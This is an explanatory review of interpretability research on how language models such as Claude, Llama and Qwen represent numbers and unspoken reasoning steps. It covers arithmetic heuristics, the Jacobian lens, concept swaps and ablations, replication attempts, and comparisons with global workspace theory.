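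When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers also traced the sum in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations written by people, but had to learn to calculate without such a guide. This supports the sceptics' view that a model's fluent explanation need not describe anything the model did, but it gives little evidence about how abstract the calculation was.

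### Sums without a plus sign

Claude's feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active in astronomical tables as well as in sums such as "36 + 59 =", which suggests that its addition rules aren't just habits tied to text of that form. In one table, an observation started at 6 minutes past the hour and similar observations had lasted about 39 minutes, so Claude predicted that it would end at 45 minutes past.

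The same feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal began around 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The citation doesn't present a sum, so Claude had to detect that one was needed and supply the 1959 itself.

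Feucht and colleagues found the same kind of reuse in Llama with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does not move six steps around a circle of months, as might be expected since models arrange months and weekdays in circles. Of the 28 addition neurons, 16 were important for months and 15 for weekdays.

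To confirm this, the researchers searched for the small part of the activation that carries the result of each task, then patched only that part from one task into another. After a patch from the August question, Llama answered an ordinary sum with 14 or, for reasons that remain unclear, 114. Across all the month questions, the patch produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never made the name of a month more likely. In the other direction, a patch from "6 + 8 =" made Llama answer a question about months with "February".

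The researchers searched for each task separately, so they had not trained the patches to work between tasks. The number 14 also appears in neither the question about August nor its answer, so it is an intermediate value that the model never wrote out. Both facts make it less likely that the search simply found a direction that forces an output, as searches of this kind can.

These patches also showed why Llama gets some questions wrong. When Llama incorrectly answered a question such as "twenty months after October", the patch still produced the correct sum (here, 30) 63% of the time, so Llama had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues also report that Llama is surprisingly unable to do the same kind of arithmetic with remainders when the question uses only numbers. It apparently turns 14 into February without applying a general rule for dividing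 by 12 and keeping the remainder.

Changing the format of a problem is another way to test whether a mechanism is tied to particular text. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three small Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Format made a large difference to multiplication, which Llama 3 8B got right 97% of the time in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems.

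Even so, the three formats shared a small set of important neurons. Ablating these neurons impaired arithmetic in every format, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect. The researchers also took problems the model solved in one format but not another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% of those in multiplication.

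Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from a shared mechanism in the wrong state. The copying is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It covers the late layers, where the model has already worked out the answer, so the patch may have delivered only that answer. The ablations are better evidence that the formats share a mechanism, although shared neurons do not always have the same function in each format. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same kinds of heuristic in all three formats.

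### Is "ends in 9" an abstract idea?

A person can see that 59 ends in 9, but Llama receives "9", "59" and "159" as three different tokens, and nothing in the second or third marks it as containing a 9. A neuron that responds to all three is responding to a property that the model had to learn from the way people use numbers. The heuristics therefore don't rely on surface patterns in the model's input.

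These quantities also do well on several of the five tests. They affect the answer, and the model uses them in sums, dates and questions about months. It can also use them for a number that appears nowhere in the text. By these standards, "ends in 9" is a modest abstraction, comparable to "the disc on D4 is mine" in Othello-GPT.

The sceptics have a good argument about the procedure for adding. The models have abstract quantities, but they combine them using rules that each cover a limited range of cases. A person who understands addition can add two fifty-digit numbers, because the same step works in every column. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with an answer of 1,165. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the models contain one rule that would extend to numbers of any length, and the separate neurons for addition and subtraction make it less likely.

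People who have to answer instantly may also rely on estimates and memorised digits, so a fairer comparison might let the models write out their working. The neuron studies cover mostly small models. Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics in Llama 3 70B, but Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of different sizes may learn different methods.

### Three steps in order

In 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examined how a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, connects several steps of arithmetic rather than how it performs each one. Claude was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and correctly answered 49. The paper used the J-lens, which finds words that a model is disposed to say, to follow 21, 42 and 49 through the layers at the last token.

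None of the three numbers, 21, 42 and 49, appeared in the first third of the model. They then rose in the rankings together and separated at about 71% of the model's depth. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about 8% of the depth later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that the same depths mattered for the answer, in the same order.

Neither 21 nor 42 appears in the prompt or the answer. If Claude had recalled the answer to the whole expression, or combined rules that led directly from the four numbers to 49, it would not have needed 42. The trace doesn't show how Claude gets from 4 and 17 to 21, and it may well use heuristics. But whatever method it uses within each step, it appears to pass the result to the next step as a number.

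Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar with (4 + 5) × 3. Its features for 4 + 5 promoted "9" as an answer, but when the context showed that a multiplication was still to come, they also fed the 9 into that step. In another experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through a word, the J-lens showed "nine", then "seven" at later layers.

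In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda finds the three-step result particularly compelling because the values appear in exactly the order the calculation requires. He points out that the researchers sampled only some layers, so the stages may be less sharply separated than they look. He gives more weight to a check that did not use the J-lens. When the researchers estimated each value's direction from differences between average activations, the interventions worked in the same bands of layers.

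Nanda's own group failed to reproduce the arithmetic result on Qwen 3.6 27B, although it did reproduce some of the study's other findings. He says the failure could plausibly be due to experimenter error or to testing a less capable model. He also notes that many models split numbers into single digits. In such a model "21" is not a token, so the standard J-lens has no direction for it. He doesn't offer this as a reason for the failure, but it would make the result harder to reproduce in such models. For now, the evidence for the three-step sequence comes only from Claude.

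Numbers were also hard to swap in Claude. When the researchers swapped the J-lens directions for two countries, Claude usually answered as if the prompt had named the other country, but the same procedure worked poorly for number words. They suggest that Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that it uses different directions for them from those the J-lens finds. The second explanation would fit what Feucht and colleagues found in Llama. If Claude also represents a number with several components, no single direction stands for the whole number, so swapping two directions would change only part of it.

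## Swapping an unspoken step in Claude's reasoning

Many questions besides sums have a hidden middle step. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a person thinks of Texas and then of Austin, although "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. If a language model does the same, researchers should be able to replace Texas with another state inside the model and get that state's capital as the answer.

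In a 2025 study, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas that linked the features for Dallas to the answer, "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Like "Thursday" in the bank example, Sacramento is neither of the swapped concepts. Either a later part of the model used California to find the capital, or the California features already partly represented Sacramento.

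The same study found that Claude chooses rhymes in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

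Each of these examples took a lot of work because the researchers had to train a dictionary of sparse features, trace the ones that mattered for a particular prompt, and decide what each of them stood for. To try hundreds of swaps, they needed a quicker way to find a direction for a concept they had chosen beforehand.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduced such a method, the J-lens. It measures how a tiny change to an activation partway through the model would affect the final activations, from which the model predicts its next tokens. For layer ℓ, the researchers compute

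J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix in which each entry gives the effect of one number in the layer-ℓ activation on one number in the final activation. The change is at token t and its effect is at token t′, which is either the same token or a later one. The average covers many pairs of tokens in 1,000 passages of text. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

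lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

Here norm rescales its input, W_U is the output matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The J-lens direction for a word is that word's row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ.

The logit lens is the same formula without J_ℓ. It relies on a middle layer representing "spider" along the same direction as the last layer. Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, and the output matrix scored "spider" by the first and "chair" by the second. If a middle layer stored "spider" in the second number, the logit lens would read the activation (0, 5) as "chair". If later layers exchanged the two numbers, the Jacobian would turn (0, 5) into (5, 0), and the J-lens would correctly read "spider".

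Averaging matters because a concept has different effects in different texts. In a question about legs, strengthening "spider" makes "eight" more likely, while in a description of an attic it might make "web" more likely. Over a thousand unrelated passages, such effects should mostly cancel, leaving the tendency to say "spider" itself. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) analysed this average, found that a small share of the token pairs supplies most of the signal, and proposed discarding the rest as noise.

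*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the method, compares the two lenses on Google's small Gemma 3 4B model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26 of 34, shortly before "eight". With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22–24, and then body parts such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

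The J-lens supplies tens of thousands of directions, which together can rebuild almost any activation. The J-space is therefore limited to what a few of them, usually no more than 25, can rebuild with positive weights. In Claude's middle layers, about 25 are typically active at once. Together they account for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions would.

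### From spider to ant

J-lens directions can overlap, and a swap has to allow for this. Take the activation h = (3, 1, 2), and let the direction for "spider" be v_s = (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "ant" be v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot products are 3 and 2.6, but these count the overlap twice. The swap uses the amounts of the two directions that together rebuild the first two numbers, which are 2.25 and 1.25:

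2.25 v_s + 1.25 v_t = (3, 1, 0).

Exchanging the amounts gives

1.25 v_s + 2.25 v_t = (2.6, 1.8, 0),

so the new activation is (2.6, 1.8, 2). The third number, which neither direction touches, stays the same.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" at every token, Claude answered "6".

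After the swap, Claude answered "6", which is correct for an ant, though nobody had mentioned ants and Claude didn't name the animal. This is more informative than if Claude had said "ant", which would be unsurprising because the J-lens finds directions by their tendency to make Claude say particular words.

The researchers then tried 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original concept. They counted a swap as a success only if the answer that fitted the replacement became Claude's top choice. This happened in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with each of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high for such a strict measure, because only one of many possible answers fits the replacement.

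A planned rhyme is also an unspoken step until the line ends. After "The soldier marched into the night," the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The change from "coming" to "morning" matters most because Claude wrote that word before the rhyme. "Morning light" is a common phrase, so the association between the two words may have helped. The line that Claude led towards "green" in the 2025 study is harder to explain by association alone.

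### The part of a concept that changes the answer

Claude might use information about spiders that the J-lens direction for "spider" misses. To check this, the researchers built directions for unspoken concepts without the J-lens. For each concept, they collected prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it. They averaged Claude's activations on these prompts and subtracted the average across all the concepts.

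They then split each direction into a J-space part, made from 25 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance. They swapped each part in turn on a separate set of 90 two-step questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to fit the new concept |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the averaged direction | 61% |
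| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space activity held at its original values | 6% |

The last row helps explain the one above it. After the researchers swap the remainder, later layers seem to rebuild some of the new concept in the J-space, which changes the answer. When the researchers prevented this rebuilding, swapping the remainder had little effect.

These results are some of the better evidence for invariance in Claude, because the averaged directions came from prompts with different clues and questions. Claude must represent the concept similarly across those prompts, or the average would not have worked. The advantage of the J-space is less surprising, since the J-lens selects directions for their influence on later output. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) derives this preference mathematically, showing that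 the lens favours directions along which small changes grow coherently as they pass through a network. The remainder may contain much information about spiders that Claude uses for other purposes.

### One swap, several questions

The study's title refers to global workspace theory, an account of consciousness from neuroscience. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared channel that many brain systems can read. The researchers take no position on whether Claude experiences anything, but they based a test on the theory. If a concept in Claude's J-space is available to many processes, one swap should change the answers to many kinds of question.

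Researchers gave Claude prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", and made the same swap of "France" for "China" inside the model each time. Claude answered "Beijing" for the capital, "Chinese" for the language and "Asia" for the continent. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, adds that Claude answered "Yuan" for the currency. Anthropic argues that a single swap could not have changed all of these answers if Claude stored the country separately for each type of question.

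The larger test was less successful. It had 192 trials covering countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 trials, or 40%. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101, or 53%. In the numerical example, a swap at double strength would overshoot, leaving 0.25 of "spider" and 3.25 of "ant". *J-Space* reasonably treats these results as evidence that Claude reuses the concept, but not that the swap fully controls the answer.

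Most failures occurred where the original concept was weak in the J-space. Countries were the strongest and swapped most reliably, while number words were the weakest. The formula may explain this, because it gives the new concept the same strength the old one had. If an activation contains very little "France", the swap adds very little "China".

All these prompts named the original concept, so they test reuse but not unspoken steps. A smaller experiment tested both. Claude read a Spanish passage that never named its language, then answered questions that depended on the language. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model, Claude's example of an author who wrote in the language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the country's currency before the euro changed from the peseta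 to the franc. Across eight passages, answers to such questions matched the new language in almost every trial.

### Whether the concept already contains the answer

A successful swap might not involve a second step of reasoning at all. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes the problem in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. His example asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. Suppose Claude's directions were simple sums:

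France = French + country

Paris = French + capital

China = Chinese + country

Beijing = Chinese + capital

Swapping "France" for "China" adds a multiple of the difference between them, and

China − France = Chinese − French = Beijing − Paris.

Swapping the countries would then be the same edit as swapping the capitals. Claude could compute separately that the answer is something French and that it is a capital, then add the two, without needing to represent France and look up its capital.

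If this were right, the two swaps should start to work at the same point in the model. In Sonnet 4.5, in trials where the swap had succeeded, swapping the unspoken concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. Nanda finds this persuasive because swapping the unspoken concept was clearly more effective in the middle layers. The comparison depends on the J-lens finding answers as well as it finds unspoken concepts at those layers. That may not hold for every question. The answer to the spider question, for example, is a number, and J-lens directions for numbers work poorly in swaps.

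Another experiment avoids the problem, because the unspoken step has no fixed connection to the answer. Claude saw a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and learned that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. It had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then reply with a single letter. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" if the outcome was happy, and Claude answered "A"; if it was sad, the J-lens showed words such as "switch", and Claude answered "B". Swapping these strategies between the two prompts reversed both answers.

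Switching leads to B only because the last choice was A, so Claude had to combine the inserted strategy with the history in the prompt. Nanda says he has basically no good alternative explanation. The prompt's instructions did mention both strategies, but Claude still had to select the right one.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extends the swaps to models that take images as well as text. In each question, the input identifies one concept, which leads to a second, unstated concept and then to the answer. The researchers left the answer's own tokens out of the directions. Replacing the first concept could still redirect the answer, and replacing both concepts gave better control. This makes it less likely that the edits just inserted the answer's word, but the directions could still have shared a more general component such as "French".

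Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia got a different result when they tried two-step questions on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. Swapping the unspoken concept seemed at first to have some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and that they relied on pairs such as France and Paris whose directions really are related in this simple way. His explanation is plausible, but it means that their experiment provides no good evidence of a separate second step in Qwen, and the best evidence for such a step still comes from Claude.

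### What else replicated

The same group repeated several other experiments on Qwen, with mixed results.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping an item that the model has been asked to think of and name | A weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying unrelated text | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping English concepts behind questions in other languages | Replicated |
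| Finding the intended word behind a misspelling | Replicated |
| Finding a concept that a passage suggests but never names | Low scores, which Nanda still counts as a success because the test accepted only one word for each passage |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic in several steps | Failed |

They computed their J-lens from 25 short passages, compared with 1,000 for Claude. This probably doesn't explain the failures, because Anthropic found in tests that ten passages work almost as well. Nanda suggests the same possible reasons for the rhyme failure as for the arithmetic failure. He is still convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate steps, and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it. He is less sure of the finer details, which may not hold in other models.

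The J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2. In the small version, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher at all 11 layers tested, and in the medium version at 22 of 23. Fitting the J-lens to 150 passages instead of 30 made almost no difference. The J-lens isn't meant to predict the next token, and even in Claude it rarely does so before the last few layers. But it also did worse at predicting the following five tokens, which is closer to its purpose, and in the medium version its disadvantage grew for tokens further ahead.

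This failure is evidence against the J-lens being a general improvement on the logit lens. It is weaker evidence about unspoken steps, because the test did not check for them or include any swaps. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. *The Jacobian lens* (2026) reports better results in a model with 0.8 billion weights, where the J-lens made answers and intermediate concepts readable earlier than the logit lens did. Neither lens revealed much in that model on tests involving poetry or loose associations.

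Reading a concept is also easier than changing it. Nanda points out that a J-lens direction is only an estimate, so removing it leaves part of the concept behind, and adding it also adds the error. Neuronpedia, a website that offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models, warns that swaps in smaller models can easily be too strong, and that restricting them to fewer layers helps. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the model Minerva-7B, concludes that the method is more useful for reading than for intervening. This conclusion is based on only 25 prompts, and the intervention made the response worse in three of them.

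### Concepts longer than a word

The J-lens has one direction for each token in a model's vocabulary, so it can only identify concepts that fit into a single token. Which concepts fit depends on the model. Qwen's vocabulary, for example, includes Chinese tokens that each express a whole phrase. Four of them are especially interesting. Three mean roughly "what does this mean" or "what meaning", and the fourth means "this sentence".

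Nanda's group first noticed these tokens about meaning at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,", where the J-lens showed them followed shortly by "song" or "poem". The quoted line could come from an ordinary story, but the line break suggests a song or a poem. The tokens about meaning also appeared on crossword clues, wordplay and other ambiguous text, and much less often on Wikipedia articles. They became less prominent when the researchers added text that made the meaning clear.

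To test whether Qwen uses these phrases, the researchers steered it away from them. One prompt was "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Qwen normally recognised the pun, but when steered it praised eggs as a nutritious breakfast. In 50 responses to each of six prompts, steering made Qwen less likely to recognise puns, continue rhymes or respond to a request for wordplay. The researchers counted only responses that were coherent and on topic.

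If this holds up, the tokens represent something Qwen is doing with a text rather than something the text is about. A direction for "work out what this means" would be a fairly abstract thing to learn from predicting words. Nanda calls the results preliminary. Neither ablating the directions nor steering at any single token had much effect, and the tokens might only mark confusion, or accompany the process of resolving an ambiguity without causing it.

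English tokens rarely contain whole phrases, so researchers need another way to find longer concepts. Consider a prompt that asks for the name of the boundary around an object with gravity strong enough to trap light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unspoken step is "black hole". In Llama 3.1 8B, the J-lens showed only "black", in eighth place. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, an August paper, proposed a method called Concept Lens that builds on such clues:

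1. It takes high-ranking tokens such as "black" and has the model complete each one into possible concepts, given the original prompt.
2. It puts each candidate into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember the concept, followed by an unrelated sentence about Paris. The activations on that sentence, minus their usual values, give a direction for the whole phrase.
3. It ranks the candidates by how well their directions match the activation the researcher wants to read.

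The method can reveal differences that don't appear in a model's answers. Llama answered "Noor is the youngest" to both puzzles in one pair, although one of them contradicted itself. Concept Lens ranked "contradiction between the statements" highly for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one. This result comes from reading Llama's internal state without changing it, so it doesn't show that Llama used the information.

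Gong and colleagues also used the directions to swap concepts. They wrote 1,200 pairs of prompts, each pair containing the same kind of question about two different unspoken concepts, and swapped the concepts both ways. A swap succeeded if the new answer entered the model's top ten and the original answer left it. The table gives the results for the version of their method based on the J-lens.

| Model | Full swap | Only adding the new concept | Only removing the old one | Random direction |
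|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2% | 22.2% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44.2% | 31.8% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.9% | 24.8% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 15.7% | 6.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.0% | 54.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The random directions rule out general disruption as an explanation. Swapping unspoken concepts therefore works in several open models, although by a weaker standard, since their answers only had to rank in the top ten and Claude's had to rank first. Qwen 3.6 27B was the hardest of the five models to change, so Nanda's difficulties with two-step questions may be partly due to his choice of model.

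None of these controls tests whether the direction for "black hole" already contains "event horizon". This may be more likely here than with the J-lens, because each direction comes from activations recorded after the model has processed the concept's full name. By then the model may have retrieved related facts, as models do when they process "Michael Jordan". Comparing these swaps with direct swaps of the answer, layer by layer, would help settle the question.

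## Removing the active concepts: what Claude loses and what it keeps

Swapping a concept can show that Claude uses it to answer a particular question, but not how much of Claude's work depends on such concepts. Claude might need "spider" for a puzzle about legs and do nearly everything else without concepts of this kind. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested this by removing the strongest concepts from Claude Sonnet 4.5's J-space all at once and checking what the model could still do.

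### How the ablation works

At every token, the researchers picked out the ten most active J-lens directions and set the activation's strength along each to zero. They repeated this across a band of layers. J-lens directions make Claude more likely to say particular words, so removing them could stop it from writing its answer. To avoid this, the researchers kept the direction for any word among Claude's ten most likely next tokens in a normal run. In the question about the animal that spins webs, for example, the ablation should remove "spider" but keep "8".

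The researchers used three strengths of ablation, light, medium and heavy, which differed in the range of layers they covered. As a control, they removed random directions over the medium range.

Claude normally gets nearly all of the two-step questions right, but heavy ablation reduced its accuracy almost to zero. On ordinary text, the ablation disturbed Claude's predictions much less at most tokens. Where it changed them, the original prediction had often depended on something Claude had to work out from the context. In one passage, Claude had to work out the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. After the ablation, it still continued the passage fluently, but with a generic guess that no longer reflected that nationality.

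### Fourteen tasks

The researchers then gave Claude fourteen tasks and compared its scores with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that they left intact.

| Effect of the ablation on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even with heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, extracting an answer from a passage, picking the odd one out |
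| Scores fell well below Haiku 4.5's | Two-step questions, completing analogies, summarising, translating, writing sonnets, answering trivia questions, decoding a cipher that shifts each letter of the alphabet |
| Much less damage when Claude wrote out its working | School mathematics problems, tested with and without written working |

Most of the tasks Claude can still do after the removal only require it to choose a label or find words already in the prompt, while most of the others require it to come up with the content itself. The exam and trivia questions both test knowledge, but only the exam lists the possible answers. So the J-space may matter more for producing an answer than for recognising one.

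Long answers are also easier to disrupt. Small errors can accumulate over a sonnet, and the ablation spares only the words Claude is about to write, so it can remove a rhyme planned for the end of the line. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the answers to analogies, trivia and two-step questions are short.

The results support one of the sceptics' complaints. If Claude can write fluently and do well on a multiple-choice exam without its most active J-space concepts, neither ability is good evidence that a model is reasoning with such concepts.

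Writing out its working probably protects Claude's mathematics because Claude no longer has to hold every intermediate result in its activations. If a problem requires it to add 4 and 17 and then double the result, it can write "21" and read it back at later tokens. It probably also helps that the ablation spares Claude's likely next words, which include "21" when Claude is about to write it. If Claude has to answer at once, 21 is a step it never writes down, and the ablation can remove it. Similarly, when researchers disabled the attention heads for relations in the model Gemma 4, it recovered fully once it could write out its reasoning.

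A separate test used a narrower band of layers and stricter controls. The researchers asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness, and with the ablation its descriptions became detached and mechanical. Other changes of matching size to the activations had little effect, so the result depended on which directions the researchers removed. Claude's descriptions became flat in the same way when it wrote about another person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The ablation therefore seems to affect how Claude writes about experience in general, and the result is not evidence that Claude has experiences. Claude's short stories became only slightly worse.

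### A passage in Spanish

Ablation removes many concepts together, so it can't show which one a task needed. The swap of "Spanish" for "French" is more precise. The earlier questions about authors, greetings and currencies came from a larger experiment, in which the researchers gave Claude four kinds of task on each of eight passages. All four depended on the passage's language, which the text never named.

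| Task | Normal answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage. If Claude had relied on the swapped concept, it should have taken the whole passage to be French and missed the change of language.

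The J-lens showed the word "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks, so the concept was present when Claude continued the passage, but changing it did not affect the continuation. Ablations also showed that BERT contains information it doesn't use, but here the model used the concept for some tasks and not for others. *J-Space* describes this as two routes, only one of which the swap disrupts.

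The experiment doesn't show that Claude can continue a Spanish passage without any concept of Spanish. The researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question and left the passage alone. When Claude continued the text, it could still have drawn on the activations at the Spanish words, including any concept of Spanish there.

### Counting characters in a line

A second experiment used information that Claude doesn't normally put in its J-space. Some texts break their lines at a fixed width, so to continue one, a model has to keep track of how many characters the line already contains. This is hard because the model receives text as tokens rather than individual characters.

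The researchers gave Claude eleven such passages and asked it to continue the text, state the number of characters, or give the first letter of that number. They then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, at every token. The results for one passage were as follows.

| Task | Numbers shown by the J-lens | Normal result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
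| Continue the passage | None | A line break at about the right width | The break in the same place |
| State the count | At 20 tokens | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 tokens | F | S |

The swap should have turned 46 into 66, so the edit was slightly inexact. This doesn't affect the last task, because every number in the sixties begins with S. That task is also the best evidence that Claude uses the count as a concept. Claude never wrote the number, and the edit inserted no letters, so some later part of the model must have derived the spelling from a number in the sixties.

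The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it looks, because a swap does very little when the original concept is nearly absent. It matters more that the numbers were missing. Claude broke the line at about the right width, so it must have had some information about the line's length, but apparently in another form.

The results for grammar were similar. When Claude predicted the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it chose "unacceptable", but the J-lens did not show "adjective" anywhere in the passage. When Claude was asked which part of speech would come next, the J-lens showed "adjective" at three tokens of the same passage.

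The researchers could also change the J-space without changing the other form of the information. They showed Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" became much stronger in the J-space, but the output of a probe for Python code that excluded the J-space hardly changed. Real Python code did activate the probe. Claude could apparently think of the code as Python while still processing it as JavaScript.

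### Routines and concepts

Claude can therefore use the same information in a fixed routine or as a concept available for new purposes. The sceptics' account of specialised mechanisms describes quite well how Claude uses the count to break lines. But Claude can also put the count in its J-space when a question requires it, and then report it or work out how to spell it, so its use of the count passes the test of reuse by different operations.

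Even the routine goes beyond surface patterns in the usual sense, because the length of a line is not visible in the tokens. But it seems to lack flexibility. Those who believe models use abstract concepts and those who believe they rely on narrow mechanisms may both be right about the same model, or even the same piece of information.

Arithmetic combines the two. In a further experiment on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the researchers swapped the numbers and operations inside Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the first addition takes place outside the J-space. But the result, 21, does enter it:

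- When the researchers replaced 21 with 63, the answer 133 became much more likely, because 63 × 2 + 7 = 133.
- When they replaced 42 with 63, the answer 70 became much more likely, because 63 + 7 = 70.
- When they replaced "doubled" with "tripled", Claude answered 70, because 21 × 3 + 7 = 70.

The same inserted number led to different answers depending on which step it replaced, so it did not simply push Claude towards one output.

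Two tests adapted from research on people separate routine and flexible uses in another way. In one, Claude read, for example, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country it described or a different country. Across 63 items, removing the implied concept from the earlier J-space layers hardly affected how well Claude named it, but made Claude fail about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid that concept. Removing a different concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. Claude apparently needs the concept of France in those layers to avoid saying "France", but not to say it.

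*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results from the other test. Claude had to learn that a sequence beginning with one word, such as "violin", always ended with another, such as "river". Ablating the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent. A habit of following one word directly with another would explain correct predictions only in the adjacent case.

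### The brain's global workspace

Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, see close parallels between the J-space and the brain. In both, a small part of the information is available for report and reasoning, while routine processing goes on without it. They also see important differences. The J-space has no dedicated units like the long-range neurons that the theory assigns to the workspace, and Claude has no body or lasting memory of events. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, whereas Claude processes each token in a single pass through its layers. They also questioned whether concepts enter the J-space all at once, as the theory requires, and thought 25 active concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items people can hold in mind. Later experiments partly addressed both points, finding that blended inputs settled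 on one country or the other and that only about six unrelated words from a list were present at a time. Patrick Butlin and his co-authors, who study possible consciousness in AI, accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations but want more evidence that they form a single workspace. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* argues that a version of the theory reduced to what a system can report is scientifically trivial. But the ablation tested more than reporting, since it also impaired silent reasoning.

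### What the ablation leaves behind

The J-space accounts for under 10% of the variation in Claude's activations, and much of the rest seems to be bookkeeping. Sparse features outside the J-space include one for the loop variable in code and another for the first digit of a page range in a citation.

Some of what Claude keeps could still be abstract. The J-lens finds only concepts that fit into one token, so for "photosynthesis" it shows the fragment "phot". The researchers built directions for whole words by averaging Claude's activations just before it would say them. When they used these directions to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude's answer changed from Russian to German. The same swap did not work with the J-lens directions for the first fragments of the two names. An ablation based on single tokens could miss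 such concepts, so a task that survives it may still depend on an abstract concept, which makes survival less informative than failure.

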